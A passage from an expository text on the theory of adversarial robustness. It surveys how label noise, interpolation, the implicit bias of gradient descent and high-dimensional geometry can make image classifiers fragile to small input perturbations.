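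then with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu(C)/4$. Roughly speaking, the proof loses one factor of two by considering only the more common class and another by discarding balls that hold too little probability. For ten balls that cover all the data, with the same 1% noise and $\alpha$ at 5%, the requirement rises from 5,300 examples to about 48,000 and the guaranteed risk falls from 100% to 25%.

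Being able to choose $C$ can make the bound more useful. If a tenth of the data sits in a clump small enough for one ball to cover, $C$ can be that clump. A number of examples proportional to $1/\eta$ then guarantees an adversarial risk of 2.5%, however spread out the rest of the data is.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They began with a toy version built from two images, a 0 and a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples was one of these images plus random pixel noise. They flipped some of the labels, trained a four-layer network and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase the network's error while keeping the total change within a set radius, here 64/255.

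When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each digit were too alike for the network to fit the flipped labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network could tell examples apart and fitted every label. At the strongest setting, test error stayed near zero over a range of label noise rates, while adversarial error rose sharply. Since the flipped labels did little harm until the network fitted them, the experiment supports memorization as the cause of the rise in adversarial error.

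The researchers also plotted the network's internal representation of the data and found that most successful attacks had ended up close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as the theorem would suggest. After 20 training steps, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the flipped ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps. When they trained a convolutional network on the full MNIST data, adversarial error again rose much faster than test error as they randomized more labels.

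Sanyal and colleagues later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, in results that Paleka and Sanyal reproduce. A DenseNet121 network trained with 10% label noise reached an adversarial error of 80% at a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004 on a 0–1 scale. With 70% noise, it reached the same error at a radius of 0.001. Both radii are far below the usual 8/255, where an ordinarily trained network already fails on every image and label noise can't make the result worse.

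The standard data sets contain some wrong labels even without added noise. Sanyal and colleagues found several in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 by inspecting the training images that robustly trained networks misclassified. Ordinary training fitted all the wrong labels they identified, while two robust methods fitted none of them. One of these methods was adversarial training, which trains on worst-case perturbed versions of the inputs. The robust networks also failed on unusual but correctly labelled images, such as a cat that resembles nothing else in its class. A learner can hardly distinguish a rare example from a wrong label when the training set contains only one such image.

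A further experiment suggests that robust training ignores only some label noise. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, which must have left roughly 8,000 with wrong labels. An ordinary network fitted all of the random labels. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomized group, so it still fitted about seven in eight of the wrong labels.

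### An exact fit as an estimation error

In one theoretical example, Sanyal and colleagues connect label noise directly to the choice of function. The inputs lie on a number line, in short intervals around certain whole numbers, and the true label depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number. Some training labels are flipped.

One learner is limited to rules based on binary digits. It can't fit the flipped labels, so it picks the rule with the fewest training errors, which is the true rule if there is enough data. That rule has zero clean error and zero adversarial error for any radius below 1/4. Another learner can use any union of intervals, so it can fit every label by placing a tiny interval around each flipped example. Its clean error can still be zero because a test input almost never hits those exact spots. But every union of intervals that fits all the labels has an adversarial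 error of at least 10%.

The true rule is also a union of intervals, so the second learner failed to find a robust and accurate function only because it fit every label.

Even so, Sanyal and colleagues don't regard label noise as the only cause, and they state that removing wrong labels doesn't make networks robust. In one experiment, they trained one network on the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, and another on its broader categories. When both were scored on the broader categories, the first was more robust. Both networks saw the same images, so a difference in label noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the gain to better internal representations.

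### Where the wrong labels fall

Paleka and Sanyal's bound assumes uniform noise, where every training label has the same chance of being wrong. This is close to the worst case. They compare uniform noise with a poisoner who can plant the same number of wrong labels anywhere. With twice the perturbation radius and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, uniform noise guarantees at least half the adversarial risk that the poisoner does, provided that the poisoner's own effect is substantial. Random flips are effective because enough of them will reach every place a poisoner would have chosen.

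Human labeling mistakes are less evenly spread than uniform label noise. Paleka and Sanyal give an example where half the data falls into a few common groups and the other half into a very large number of rare ones. A modest training set contains examples from only a small fraction of the rare groups. If only rare groups have wrong labels, an interpolating classifier can confine its errors to those few groups, which keeps its adversarial risk small. If the same overall share of wrong labels is spread uniformly, a constant share of all the data becomes vulnerable.

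They tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 relabelled by people. Three people labelled each image, and the majority label was wrong for about 9% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100. Networks that fitted these human errors were more robust than networks that fitted the same amount of uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled also tended to be atypical, according to a score that measures how much a network's ability to classify an image correctly depends on having trained on it.

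This experiment is strong evidence that wrong labels are not the main cause of fragility on CIFAR-10. Replacing the original labels with ones that are 9% wrong barely affected robustness, so the errors in the original labels are unlikely to explain why ordinary networks fail completely at 8/255.

### The cost of interpolation in regression

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Jingfu Peng and Yuhong Yang calculated how much robustness any interpolating method must lose. In their setting, the output is $Y=f^*(X)+\xi$, where $f^*$ is the true function and $\xi$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Inputs are spread fairly evenly over the $d$-dimensional unit cube. The adversary moves the input $X$ to a point $X'$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction at $X'$ and the true value $f^*(X)$.

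How well anyone can do depends on how smooth $f^*$ is, which a number $\beta$ measures. For the worst function of a given smoothness, the best achievable adversarial risk is of order

$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The right-hand part is the usual error from limited data. The left-hand part arises because the true function changes when the input moves, so even a learner that knew $f^*$ would still have this error.

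Now require the learner to fit every training label to within a tolerance $\delta$. The best achievable risk gains an extra term,

$$\int \mathbb E\ \max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx,$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero. The formula is easiest to understand when the true function is zero everywhere. Each training label is then pure noise, so a learner that fits label $i$ to within $\delta$ must predict a value at least $|\xi_i|-\delta$ away from zero at that point. The adversary searches all the training points within reach and moves the input to the one with the largest remaining error. The integral averages the resulting loss over the cube.

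No interpolating method can avoid this term, and for some methods it is the only error that interpolation adds. Peng and Yang prove this by taking a good non-interpolating estimator and changing its value only at the training points, just enough to fit the labels within the tolerance. Changes at isolated points don't affect the clean risk, so interpolation does no apparent harm until there is an adversary. The same result holds for continuous or smooth functions that return to the original estimator quickly enough around each training point. A better architecture therefore can't remove the extra term as long as the network fits noisy labels closely.

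The size of the term depends on $\delta$:

| Tolerance $\delta$ | Effect on the best achievable adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| At least a sufficiently large multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$ | None, apart from constant factors |
| At least a constant, but at most a multiple of $(\log n)^t$ with $t<1/2$ | From a radius of about $n^{-1/d}$, the risk falls more slowly than any power of $n$ |
| At most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, including an exact fit | The extra term is of order $n\varepsilon^d$ while that is small. From a radius of about $n^{-1/d}$, the risk no longer goes to zero, and at slightly larger radii it grows like $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$ |

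The threshold is at $\sqrt{\log n}$ because the largest of $n$ normally distributed errors is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or 4.7 standard deviations for 50,000 examples. With a tolerance that wide, the true function usually counts as an interpolator, so the harmless case hardly involves fitting noise.

A simulation shows the pattern. It uses 80 training points, each with one input between −2 and 2 and a label equal to $x^3-x$ plus noise with variance 0.5. The figures are median squared errors over 100 repetitions.

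| Estimator | No attack | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, adjusted to within about 0.9 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, adjusted to within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel regression, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer neural network of minimum norm, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

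Local polynomial regression fits a smooth curve to the data around each input. The singular-kernel method does the same but gives unlimited weight to training points at distance zero, much like the voting classifier of Belkin and colleagues. Without an attack, its error is only slightly higher than the smooth fit's, but a shift of 0.05 makes it about nine times as high. The neural network does badly even without an attack, and its results vary widely between repetitions, so it is a poor example of benign overfitting.

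### Why more data can hurt an interpolator

For a fixed radius, a larger training set puts more training points within the adversary's reach. Each point's label has its own noise, and the adversary can choose the worst. An estimator that averages over neighbouring labels benefits from the extra points because their errors cancel, but one that fits every label reproduces each error, so the largest error within reach tends to grow. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. When enough points are within reach, an exact fit has a higher adversarial risk than a rule that always predicts zero.

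In their simulation, the true function was $x+\cos(3x)$ and the radius was 0.1. When they increased the training set from 80 to 300 points, the median adversarial error of local polynomial regression fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while that of the singular-kernel interpolator rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

The extra term predicts these last two figures quite well. The adversary can reach an interval of length 0.2 out of a range of 4, which contains on average 4 training points when there are 80 in total and 15 when there are 300. With a noise variance of 0.5, the largest squared error averages about 1.2 among 4 points and about 2.2 among 15. The estimate ignores changes in the true function and the details of the kernel, so the close match is partly luck. The match still suggests that most of the interpolator's adversarial error comes from the worst label within reach.

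The wave model also became fragile as data accumulated, but for a different reason. Its labels were all correct, and its number of features grew with the data. In this regression setting, the extra term disappears when there is no noise, and an interpolator can reach the best possible rate at any sample size.

### Whether the theory reaches image classifiers

Peng and Yang conclude from their results that overparameterized deep networks that interpolate are "fundamentally incapable of achieving robustness", and they suggest that interpolation may be a key reason for the fragility of deep learning. These conclusions are hard to accept because of the dimension of images.

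Interpolation seriously harms robustness once the adversary's radius reaches the order of $n^{-1/d}$, for $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, because the adversary can then expect to find a training point within reach. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more careful count halves this, because a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. Both values are far above 8/255, or about 0.03. If images were spread evenly over the space of possible images, the expected number of training images within 8/255 of a test image would be around $10^{-3689}$. The extra term would then be negligible, and some interpolating method would be as robust as the best non-interpolating one, up to constant factors.

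Peng and Yang note that high dimension protects interpolators because it leaves more room between training points. Their only test on real data predicts the fuel consumption of cars from two or seven inputs, and interpolation did less relative damage with seven inputs than with two. None of this contradicts their theorem, which gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of interpolating networks. But in 3,072 dimensions and at the usual radius, the bound is no higher than the one for every other estimator.

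Evenly spread data is a poor model of photographs. With $\beta=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, the ordinary error term $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ is still 0.993 after 50,000 examples, so the theory would not explain how models learn to classify images at all. Real images must have more structure. A common suggestion is that they lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels, in which case this smaller intrinsic dimension could replace $d$.

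The argument would hold only if the intrinsic dimension were tiny. Setting $50{,}000^{-1/k}$ equal to 8/255 gives a $k$ of about 3, and the more careful count gives about 4. Changes in an object's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness already account for four dimensions, before counting differences in what the photographs show. An intrinsic dimension of 10 would give a critical radius of about 0.34, or roughly 0.17 with the more careful count.

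Paleka and Sanyal found the same problem with their own bound. At a radius of 0.2, covering all possible MNIST images with small enough balls takes an impossibly large number of examples. They estimate $10^{784}$, although an exact count with five cubes along each of 784 dimensions gives about $10^{548}$. Yet experiments with only 50,000 images show a strong effect.

They also checked whether a low intrinsic dimension $k$ could explain the CIFAR-10 results. If it did, the noise rate needed for a given adversarial error should be proportional to $1/\varepsilon^k$. In the DenseNet121 experiment, quadrupling the radius $\varepsilon$ reduced the required noise rate by a factor of seven. Solving $4^k=7$ gives a $k$ of about 1.4, which they call unrealistic. Another weakness of this explanation is that an adversary doesn't have to stay on the low-dimensional surface. Most small pixel changes probably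 lead away from it, and counting nearby training images doesn't establish how the classifier behaves there.

Paleka and Sanyal show that a better proof can't close the gap for all interpolating classifiers at once. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Even with $1.01^d$ noisy examples (about 20 trillion for $d=3{,}072$), there is very probably a classifier that fits every label and whose adversarial risk goes to zero as $d$ grows. The training points are so far apart that the classifier can isolate each wrong label, and few test inputs fall near a mislabeled point.

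Flipped labels nevertheless make real networks more fragile, so the harm must depend on how those networks fit them. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one possibility with data on a straight line in a plane. A classifier can fit a wrong label with a T-shaped region whose thin stem touches the line only at the mislabelled point, while its wide top extends just above the line. Almost no input on the line falls inside the region, so clean error stays low, but an adversary can push any input beneath the top slightly upwards into it. So a few wrong labels can make much of the data vulnerable, even if the training points are far apart. Another classifier could fit the same labels with tiny intervals on the line and remain almost entirely robust.

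Paleka and Sanyal report experiments that show similar shapes, but they don't claim that neural networks behave exactly this way. They conjecture, without proof, that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of noisy examples needed to guarantee fragility grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons. If they are right, wrong labels harm these networks far more than interpolation alone requires, and the extra harm comes from the particular exact fits that the networks represent.

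## Why gradient descent can settle on fragile networks

The wave model's features were fixed in advance, so the argument has to start again for networks that learn theirs.

The simplest network that learns its own features has two layers. Each neuron $j$ computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network then combines the neurons' outputs with a second set of weights:

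$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

As before, the sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted label. For some kinds of data, gradient descent provably leads such a network to a fragile function, even though the same network could represent a robust one.

### The margin that training maximizes

Doubling every parameter of this network multiplies its output by four but changes no predicted label. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, doubling the parameters also reduces the logistic loss, which keeps falling as correct outputs grow. Gradient descent therefore makes the parameters grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predicted labels.

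Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where that direction can end up. Their theorem covers gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, their direction converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

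Finding the smallest parameters that give every example an output of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the largest outputs for parameters of a fixed size, so theorists call this margin maximization. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the KKT conditions, but may not be a minimum. So gradient descent tends toward a large margin but does not always reach the largest one.

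As with the SVM in the wave model, a large margin does not guarantee robustness. The margin here is measured relative to the size of the parameters, while robustness depends on how quickly the output changes as the input moves, so increasing the margin can conflict with improving robustness.

### Averaging over clusters

Suppose that inputs have four coordinates and fall into four tight clusters. The clusters around (20, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 20, 0, 0) have the label +1, and those around (0, 0, 20, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 20) have the label −1. Two neurons are enough to classify them, one for each label:

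$$f(x)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)-\max(0,\,x_3+x_4)$$

The output at the first centre is 20. An adversary can bring it to zero by lowering $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 5 each and raising $x_3$ and $x_4$ by 5 each. This change has Euclidean length $\sqrt{4\cdot 5^2}=10$. All four coordinates contribute to the drop, although the input's cluster involves only the first.

A network with one neuron per cluster can avoid this if each neuron responds only when its own coordinate exceeds 10. Lowering $x_2$ or slightly raising $x_3$ or $x_4$ then has no effect. To get a negative output, the adversary has to bring $x_1$ down to about 10 and push $x_3$ or $x_4$ above 10, a change of about 14.1. This is half the distance to the nearest centre with the other label, so no classifier could protect all the clusters against larger changes.

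With four clusters the difference is modest. With 100 clusters in 400 dimensions, again half of each label, the adversary can fool the two-neuron network by changing 100 coordinates by 0.2 each, a perturbation of total length only 2. For $k$ clusters the required length is $20/\sqrt k$, while fooling the robust network still requires a length of 14.1.

The table compares the parameter norms of three networks for 100 clusters. Each network outputs exactly +1 or −1 at every cluster centre, and each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced to minimise the norm.

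| Network | Squared norm of the parameters | Shortest change to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per label | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| One neuron per cluster, without thresholds | 10 | 2.8 |
| One neuron per cluster, with thresholds | 201 | 14.1 |

The robust network has by far the largest norm, mostly because the norm includes its thresholds. Pointing a neuron at every cluster is not enough to make a network robust. In the middle row, all 50 neurons for the wrong label are exactly at the point where they start to respond, so the adversary can activate all of them with tiny changes.

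### One small change for every input

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses a comparison like the last two rows of this table to motivate a general theorem. The training set has $m$ inputs in $d$ dimensions, each of length $\sqrt d$ and nearly at right angles to the others. Each label applies to at least a fixed share of the inputs. A network with $m$ neurons can then classify every training input correctly and withstand changes up to a constant fraction of $\sqrt d$. But at every stationary point of the margin problem, a change of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the predicted label of every training input.

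The proof relies on the form that the KKT conditions give to each neuron:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is never negative, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on example $i$ and 0 if it is inactive. (Exactly at the threshold, it can lie anywhere between.) A neuron with positive $v_j$ therefore points towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. The adversary adds up all the positive training inputs, subtracts all the negative ones, and moves a positive input a short way in the opposite direction. This does two things at once:

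1. The inputs to all the positive neurons fall or stay the same. Each training example's contribution points the same way, and because the examples are nearly at right angles, they can't cancel one another.
2. The inputs to the negative neurons rise. Some of these neurons may have been inactive, but $b_j$ uses the same coefficients as $w_j$, so they cannot be far below their thresholds. Once they are active, every further step lowers the output.

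In this setting, the output on every training example is exactly +1 or −1, so a drop of 2 turns a correct answer into an equally confident wrong one.

The same perturbation, either added or subtracted, works for every training input and for every network that gradient flow can reach, whatever its width. Vardi and colleagues point out that practitioners have observed both effects: a single perturbation can fool an image classifier on many inputs, and perturbations made for one network often fool another.

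The theorem covers attacks on training inputs, not test inputs, and only for small data sets: for random inputs, $m$ can be at most of order $\sqrt d/\log d$. The effect persisted well beyond that limit in simulations with 100 to 1,000 dimensions and up to $d^{1.5}$ training examples. Moving inputs along a single direction, by much less than $\sqrt d$, flipped the classification of every example near the margin, and these examples made up at least 92% of each data set. Increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. The simulations used random labels, so they show how networks fit data but not how they generalize.

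Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to test inputs. Their data consists of $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. All examples in a cluster have the same label. About $k\ln^2 d$ training examples are enough for gradient flow to reach a network with low test error, provided it first fits the training set. Yet the same change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, added or subtracted according to the label, flips the network's prediction on nearly every test input. A robust network also exists for this data, and flipping its predictions takes a change of more than $\sqrt d/8$.

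This is a clearer case for the estimation-centric explanation than the linear problem of Ranade and Sahai. More samples were the remedy there, but this theorem still holds when the training set is larger than any fixed power of $d$. Frei and colleagues also compare the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, that classifier withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$, so the training data contained enough information for a very simple learner to find a robust classifier.

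The theorem's conditions are unrealistic. Even ten clusters at exact right angles to each other, each as wide as the theorem allows, would need about 50 million dimensions. Simulations by Vardi and colleagues suggest that these requirements come from the proof technique and that the effect occurs under much weaker conditions.

### Feature averaging and finer labels

Convergence to a stationary point can be extremely slow. Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate and trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, which nobody does in practice. A theorem about the limit of training may not apply to networks whose training stops earlier.

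*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) answers this objection by analysing gradient descent over a finite number of steps. The analysis assumes very small random initial weights, a fixed second layer, and clusters with exactly orthogonal centres. After enough steps, the weights of every positive neuron are close to an equal mixture of all the positive cluster centres, and the weights of every negative neuron are close to an equal mixture of all the negative ones. The result is essentially the two-neuron network from the example, with many copies of each neuron. It classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

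The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$. In a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, the neurons averaged in the same way after 100 steps.

Li and colleagues then changed only the labels. They trained a network to predict which of the $k$ clusters an input came from, and obtained the original label by adding up the probabilities of the clusters that share it. With these labels, gradient descent provably learns one direction per cluster, and the classifier withstands input changes of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant.

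More informative labels alone do not rule out the fragile solution. Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts the cluster labels almost perfectly but is still fragile at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, because it mixes the average of the whole class into every neuron. So the implicit bias of gradient descent favours robustness when the network is trained on cluster labels and works against it when the labels are binary.

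Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern in photographs by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They trained neurons on features from an image network that had already learned CIFAR-10. Neurons trained with two labels pointed about equally towards all five classes in their group, while those trained with ten labels pointed mainly towards one class each. The team also trained complete ResNet18 networks from scratch and attacked them with PGD. The networks trained on ten labels were more robust on the two-group task than those trained on two. The same was true on MNIST when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones.

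Sanyal and colleagues had seen a similar gain from the narrow classes of CIFAR-100. But finer labels evidently leave most of the problem unsolved, since ordinary networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes are still totally fragile. Each CIFAR-10 class may contain many clusters, such as different poses and backgrounds, that the ten labels do not separate. Averaging over $k$ clusters reduces the safe radius by a factor of about $\sqrt k$, so explaining a fiftyfold loss of robustness this way would require about 2,500 clusters.

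### How the activation changes the outcome

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the binary labels and change the neuron. A neuron without a threshold now outputs

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

which is the ordinary ReLU at $p=1$. For an input of length 1, this equals the ReLU output multiplied by the $(p-1)$th power of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. At $p=3$, a neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that lie at a wide angle to it.

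The change affects the early phase of training. When the starting weights are tiny, neurons first turn and only later grow. For a simplified training set that contains just the cluster centres, Min and Vidal show that a positive neuron turns approximately towards

$$\sum_k y_k\,p\cos^{p-1}(\mu_k,w)\,\mu_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$ and the sum covers the centres that activate the neuron. At $p=1$ all of these centres pull equally hard, and a neuron close to the class average turns further towards it. At $p=3$ the closest centre pulls hardest, and the neuron turns away from the average.

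Comparing parameter norms leads to the same conclusion. In a class of 50 clusters whose centres have length 1, a neuron that points at their average has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{50}$ with each centre. For it to output 1 at each centre, the product of its incoming and outgoing weights must be $50^{p/2}$, which is about 7 for $p=1$ and 354 for $p=3$. Fifty separate neurons need a total of 50 whatever $p$ is. Averaging therefore needs a smaller norm than separate neurons for the ordinary ReLU ($p=1$), the same norm at $p=2$ and a much larger one at $p=3$.

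With centres of length 1 and $K$ clusters in total, changes of size about $1/\sqrt K$ can make the averaged classifier fail. The classifier with separate neurons withstands changes up to about 0.71 when $p$ is at least 2. Min and Vidal prove this for the two functions, but they only conjecture that training reaches them, and support the conjecture with a simulation of ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in their own setting, but the half about robust networks still has no full proof.

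On real images, networks with a larger $p$ were more robust at telling odd from even digits, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. The explanation for clustered data therefore doesn't fully account for the gain in robustness.

### Fragility before any training

Small perturbations can also flip the output of networks with random weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any given input $x$ and nearly all choices of random weights, a change of size $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. The result holds for every input distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists. Gradient flow on the input finds this change, which may help explain why simple attacks succeed.

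*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved a similar result for networks of fixed depth with a much wider range of layer widths. The proof shows that such a network is nearly linear in a fairly large region around the input. A small change to the input can flip the sign of a random linear function $w\cdot x$. This is because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given input, so the size of $w\cdot x$ is typically about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Dividing by the slope $\|w\|$ gives a distance to the boundary of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. For an image of 3,072 numbers, that is less than 2% of the input's length.

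These flips aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a network with random weights is right only about half the time on a balanced two-class problem, even on unperturbed inputs. Training also hasn't moved its decision boundary away from the inputs. The theorems are relevant to trained networks only if training largely preserves the near-linearity and the short distances to the boundary. Bartlett and colleagues don't establish whether it does.

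In the 100-cluster example, inputs have length 20 in 400 dimensions, so a random linear function typically changes sign within a distance of about 1. The input must move a distance of 2 to flip the sign of the averaged network's output, and 14.1 to flip the robust network's. Training that leads to averaging would therefore improve robustness over a random start, but only slightly compared with what is possible.

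### Architecture, initialization or both

The random-network theorems don't rule out robust weights, because they cover most weights but not all, and the robust network of Frei and colleagues is one of the exceptions. Of the three sources of adversarial risk, the class of two-layer ReLU networks adds little in the cluster problem, and the learner causes almost all of the avoidable risk.

Random initialization can't be the whole explanation either. The results of Vardi and Frei hold for any starting point from which gradient flow fits the training data, including the robust network itself, scaled up so that its loss is low. That network already classifies the training set correctly, but it is not a stationary point of the margin problem, so continued training would eventually make it fragile. This could take impractically long, and a good starting point might well protect a network if training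 stops early.

Architecture still matters because it determines which functions can be computed with small parameters. With the same data, labels and training algorithm, replacing the ReLU with its cube makes separate neurons require smaller parameters than averaged ones. Depth also matters for random networks. Bartlett and colleagues show that when depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because changing the input barely changes the output.

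For two-layer networks on clustered data, the ReLU and margin-maximizing training together are enough to cause fragility, without random initialization. For deeper networks, the evidence does not show which cause is responsible. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd from even digits, with MNIST images rescaled to length 28, and found adversarial examples for most images at a distance of a few units. The random-network theory predicts distances of about 1. Averaging over ten clusters of digits would give about 9 if the digits were orthogonal, but raw MNIST images are not orthogonal. The observed distances fall between the two estimates, so they could reflect near-linearity left over from initialization, averaging during training, or both.

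## Whether a robust classifier exists and can be learned

In the cluster problems, theorists chose the data so that a robust classifier existed. Nobody can write down such a classifier for photographs, so the estimation-centric explanation depends on some other reason to think one exists. Frank (2024) recalls in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for two-class problems, some classifier always attains the lowest possible adversarial risk. But that risk could be as high as 1/2, no better than always predicting the same class, in which case no change to the learner would help.

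### Concentration on a sphere

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the most general argument for doubting that a robust classifier exists. Suppose inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, or 0.018 for $n=3{,}072$. If a classifier cuts the sphere at the equator, nearly every point therefore lies within a few hundredths of the cut.

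No other cut does better. By a classical result called the isoperimetric inequality, if a region covers at least half the sphere, then at least as many points lie within a given distance of it as lie within that distance of a half-sphere. The proof for classifiers takes three steps:

1. Pick a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. There is always at least one.
2. The rest of the sphere covers at least half, so the points farther than $\varepsilon$ from it make up at most $\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere.
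3. Only those points are safe from the adversary. If the class is nowhere more than $V$ times as dense as a uniform distribution, its safe share is at most $V$ times as large.

So for a random input from that class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that an adversary can change its label is at least

$$1-V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

If each of two classes fills one half of the sphere, $V$ is 2. With 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 0.1, all but about three in ten million inputs are vulnerable. In 10 dimensions, the formula gives no guarantee. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes a similar result for strings of $n$ bits, where flipping on the order of $\sqrt n$ bits can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

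In the example with two half-spheres, though, the adversary moves inputs across the true boundary between the classes, so the right answer changes too. The theorem applies to every classifier because it doesn't distinguish these changes from adversarial examples in the usual sense.

The bound also depends heavily on $V$. At a radius of 0.1, it becomes useless once $V$ exceeds about 7 million, and a little structure is enough to make $V$ that large. For example, if 23 particular coordinates out of 3,072 are positive for every input in a class, $V$ is already $2^{23}$, or about 8 million.

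For the usual test on CIFAR-10, the argument would fail even if the data were evenly spread. Shafahi and colleagues prove a second theorem for the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but under the $\ell_\infty$ norm its bound does not grow with the dimension. When the adversary may change every value by up to 8/255, the theorem guarantees only that a region covering half the cube expands to 53% of it. A classifier that uses only one pixel comes very close to this minimum. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, rather than the dimension, is the primary cause of fragility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also doubts that the sphere bound alone explains practical adversarial examples.

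### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes that don't touch, a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. A rule that checks whether an input is more than 1.15 from the centre classifies every point correctly, even after any change smaller than 0.15.

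A ReLU network trained on 50 million examples made no errors on 20 million random test points. But an attack that moved inputs along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains why such rare errors can be so close. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

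$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. At an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.10. Doubling it requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. The trained networks came close to this limit, so rearranging their errors could not have made them much more robust.

This limit applies only to imperfect classifiers. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates such results from bounds that hold even for a classifier with no test errors. A perfect classifier exists for the concentric spheres, and Gilmer and colleagues showed that training can find it. They used a network whose neurons square their inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. When they trained it on unlimited fresh data, every coefficient ended up in the range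 that perfect classification requires. When they trained it on one million examples, the network again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but more than half of its coefficients were outside that range.

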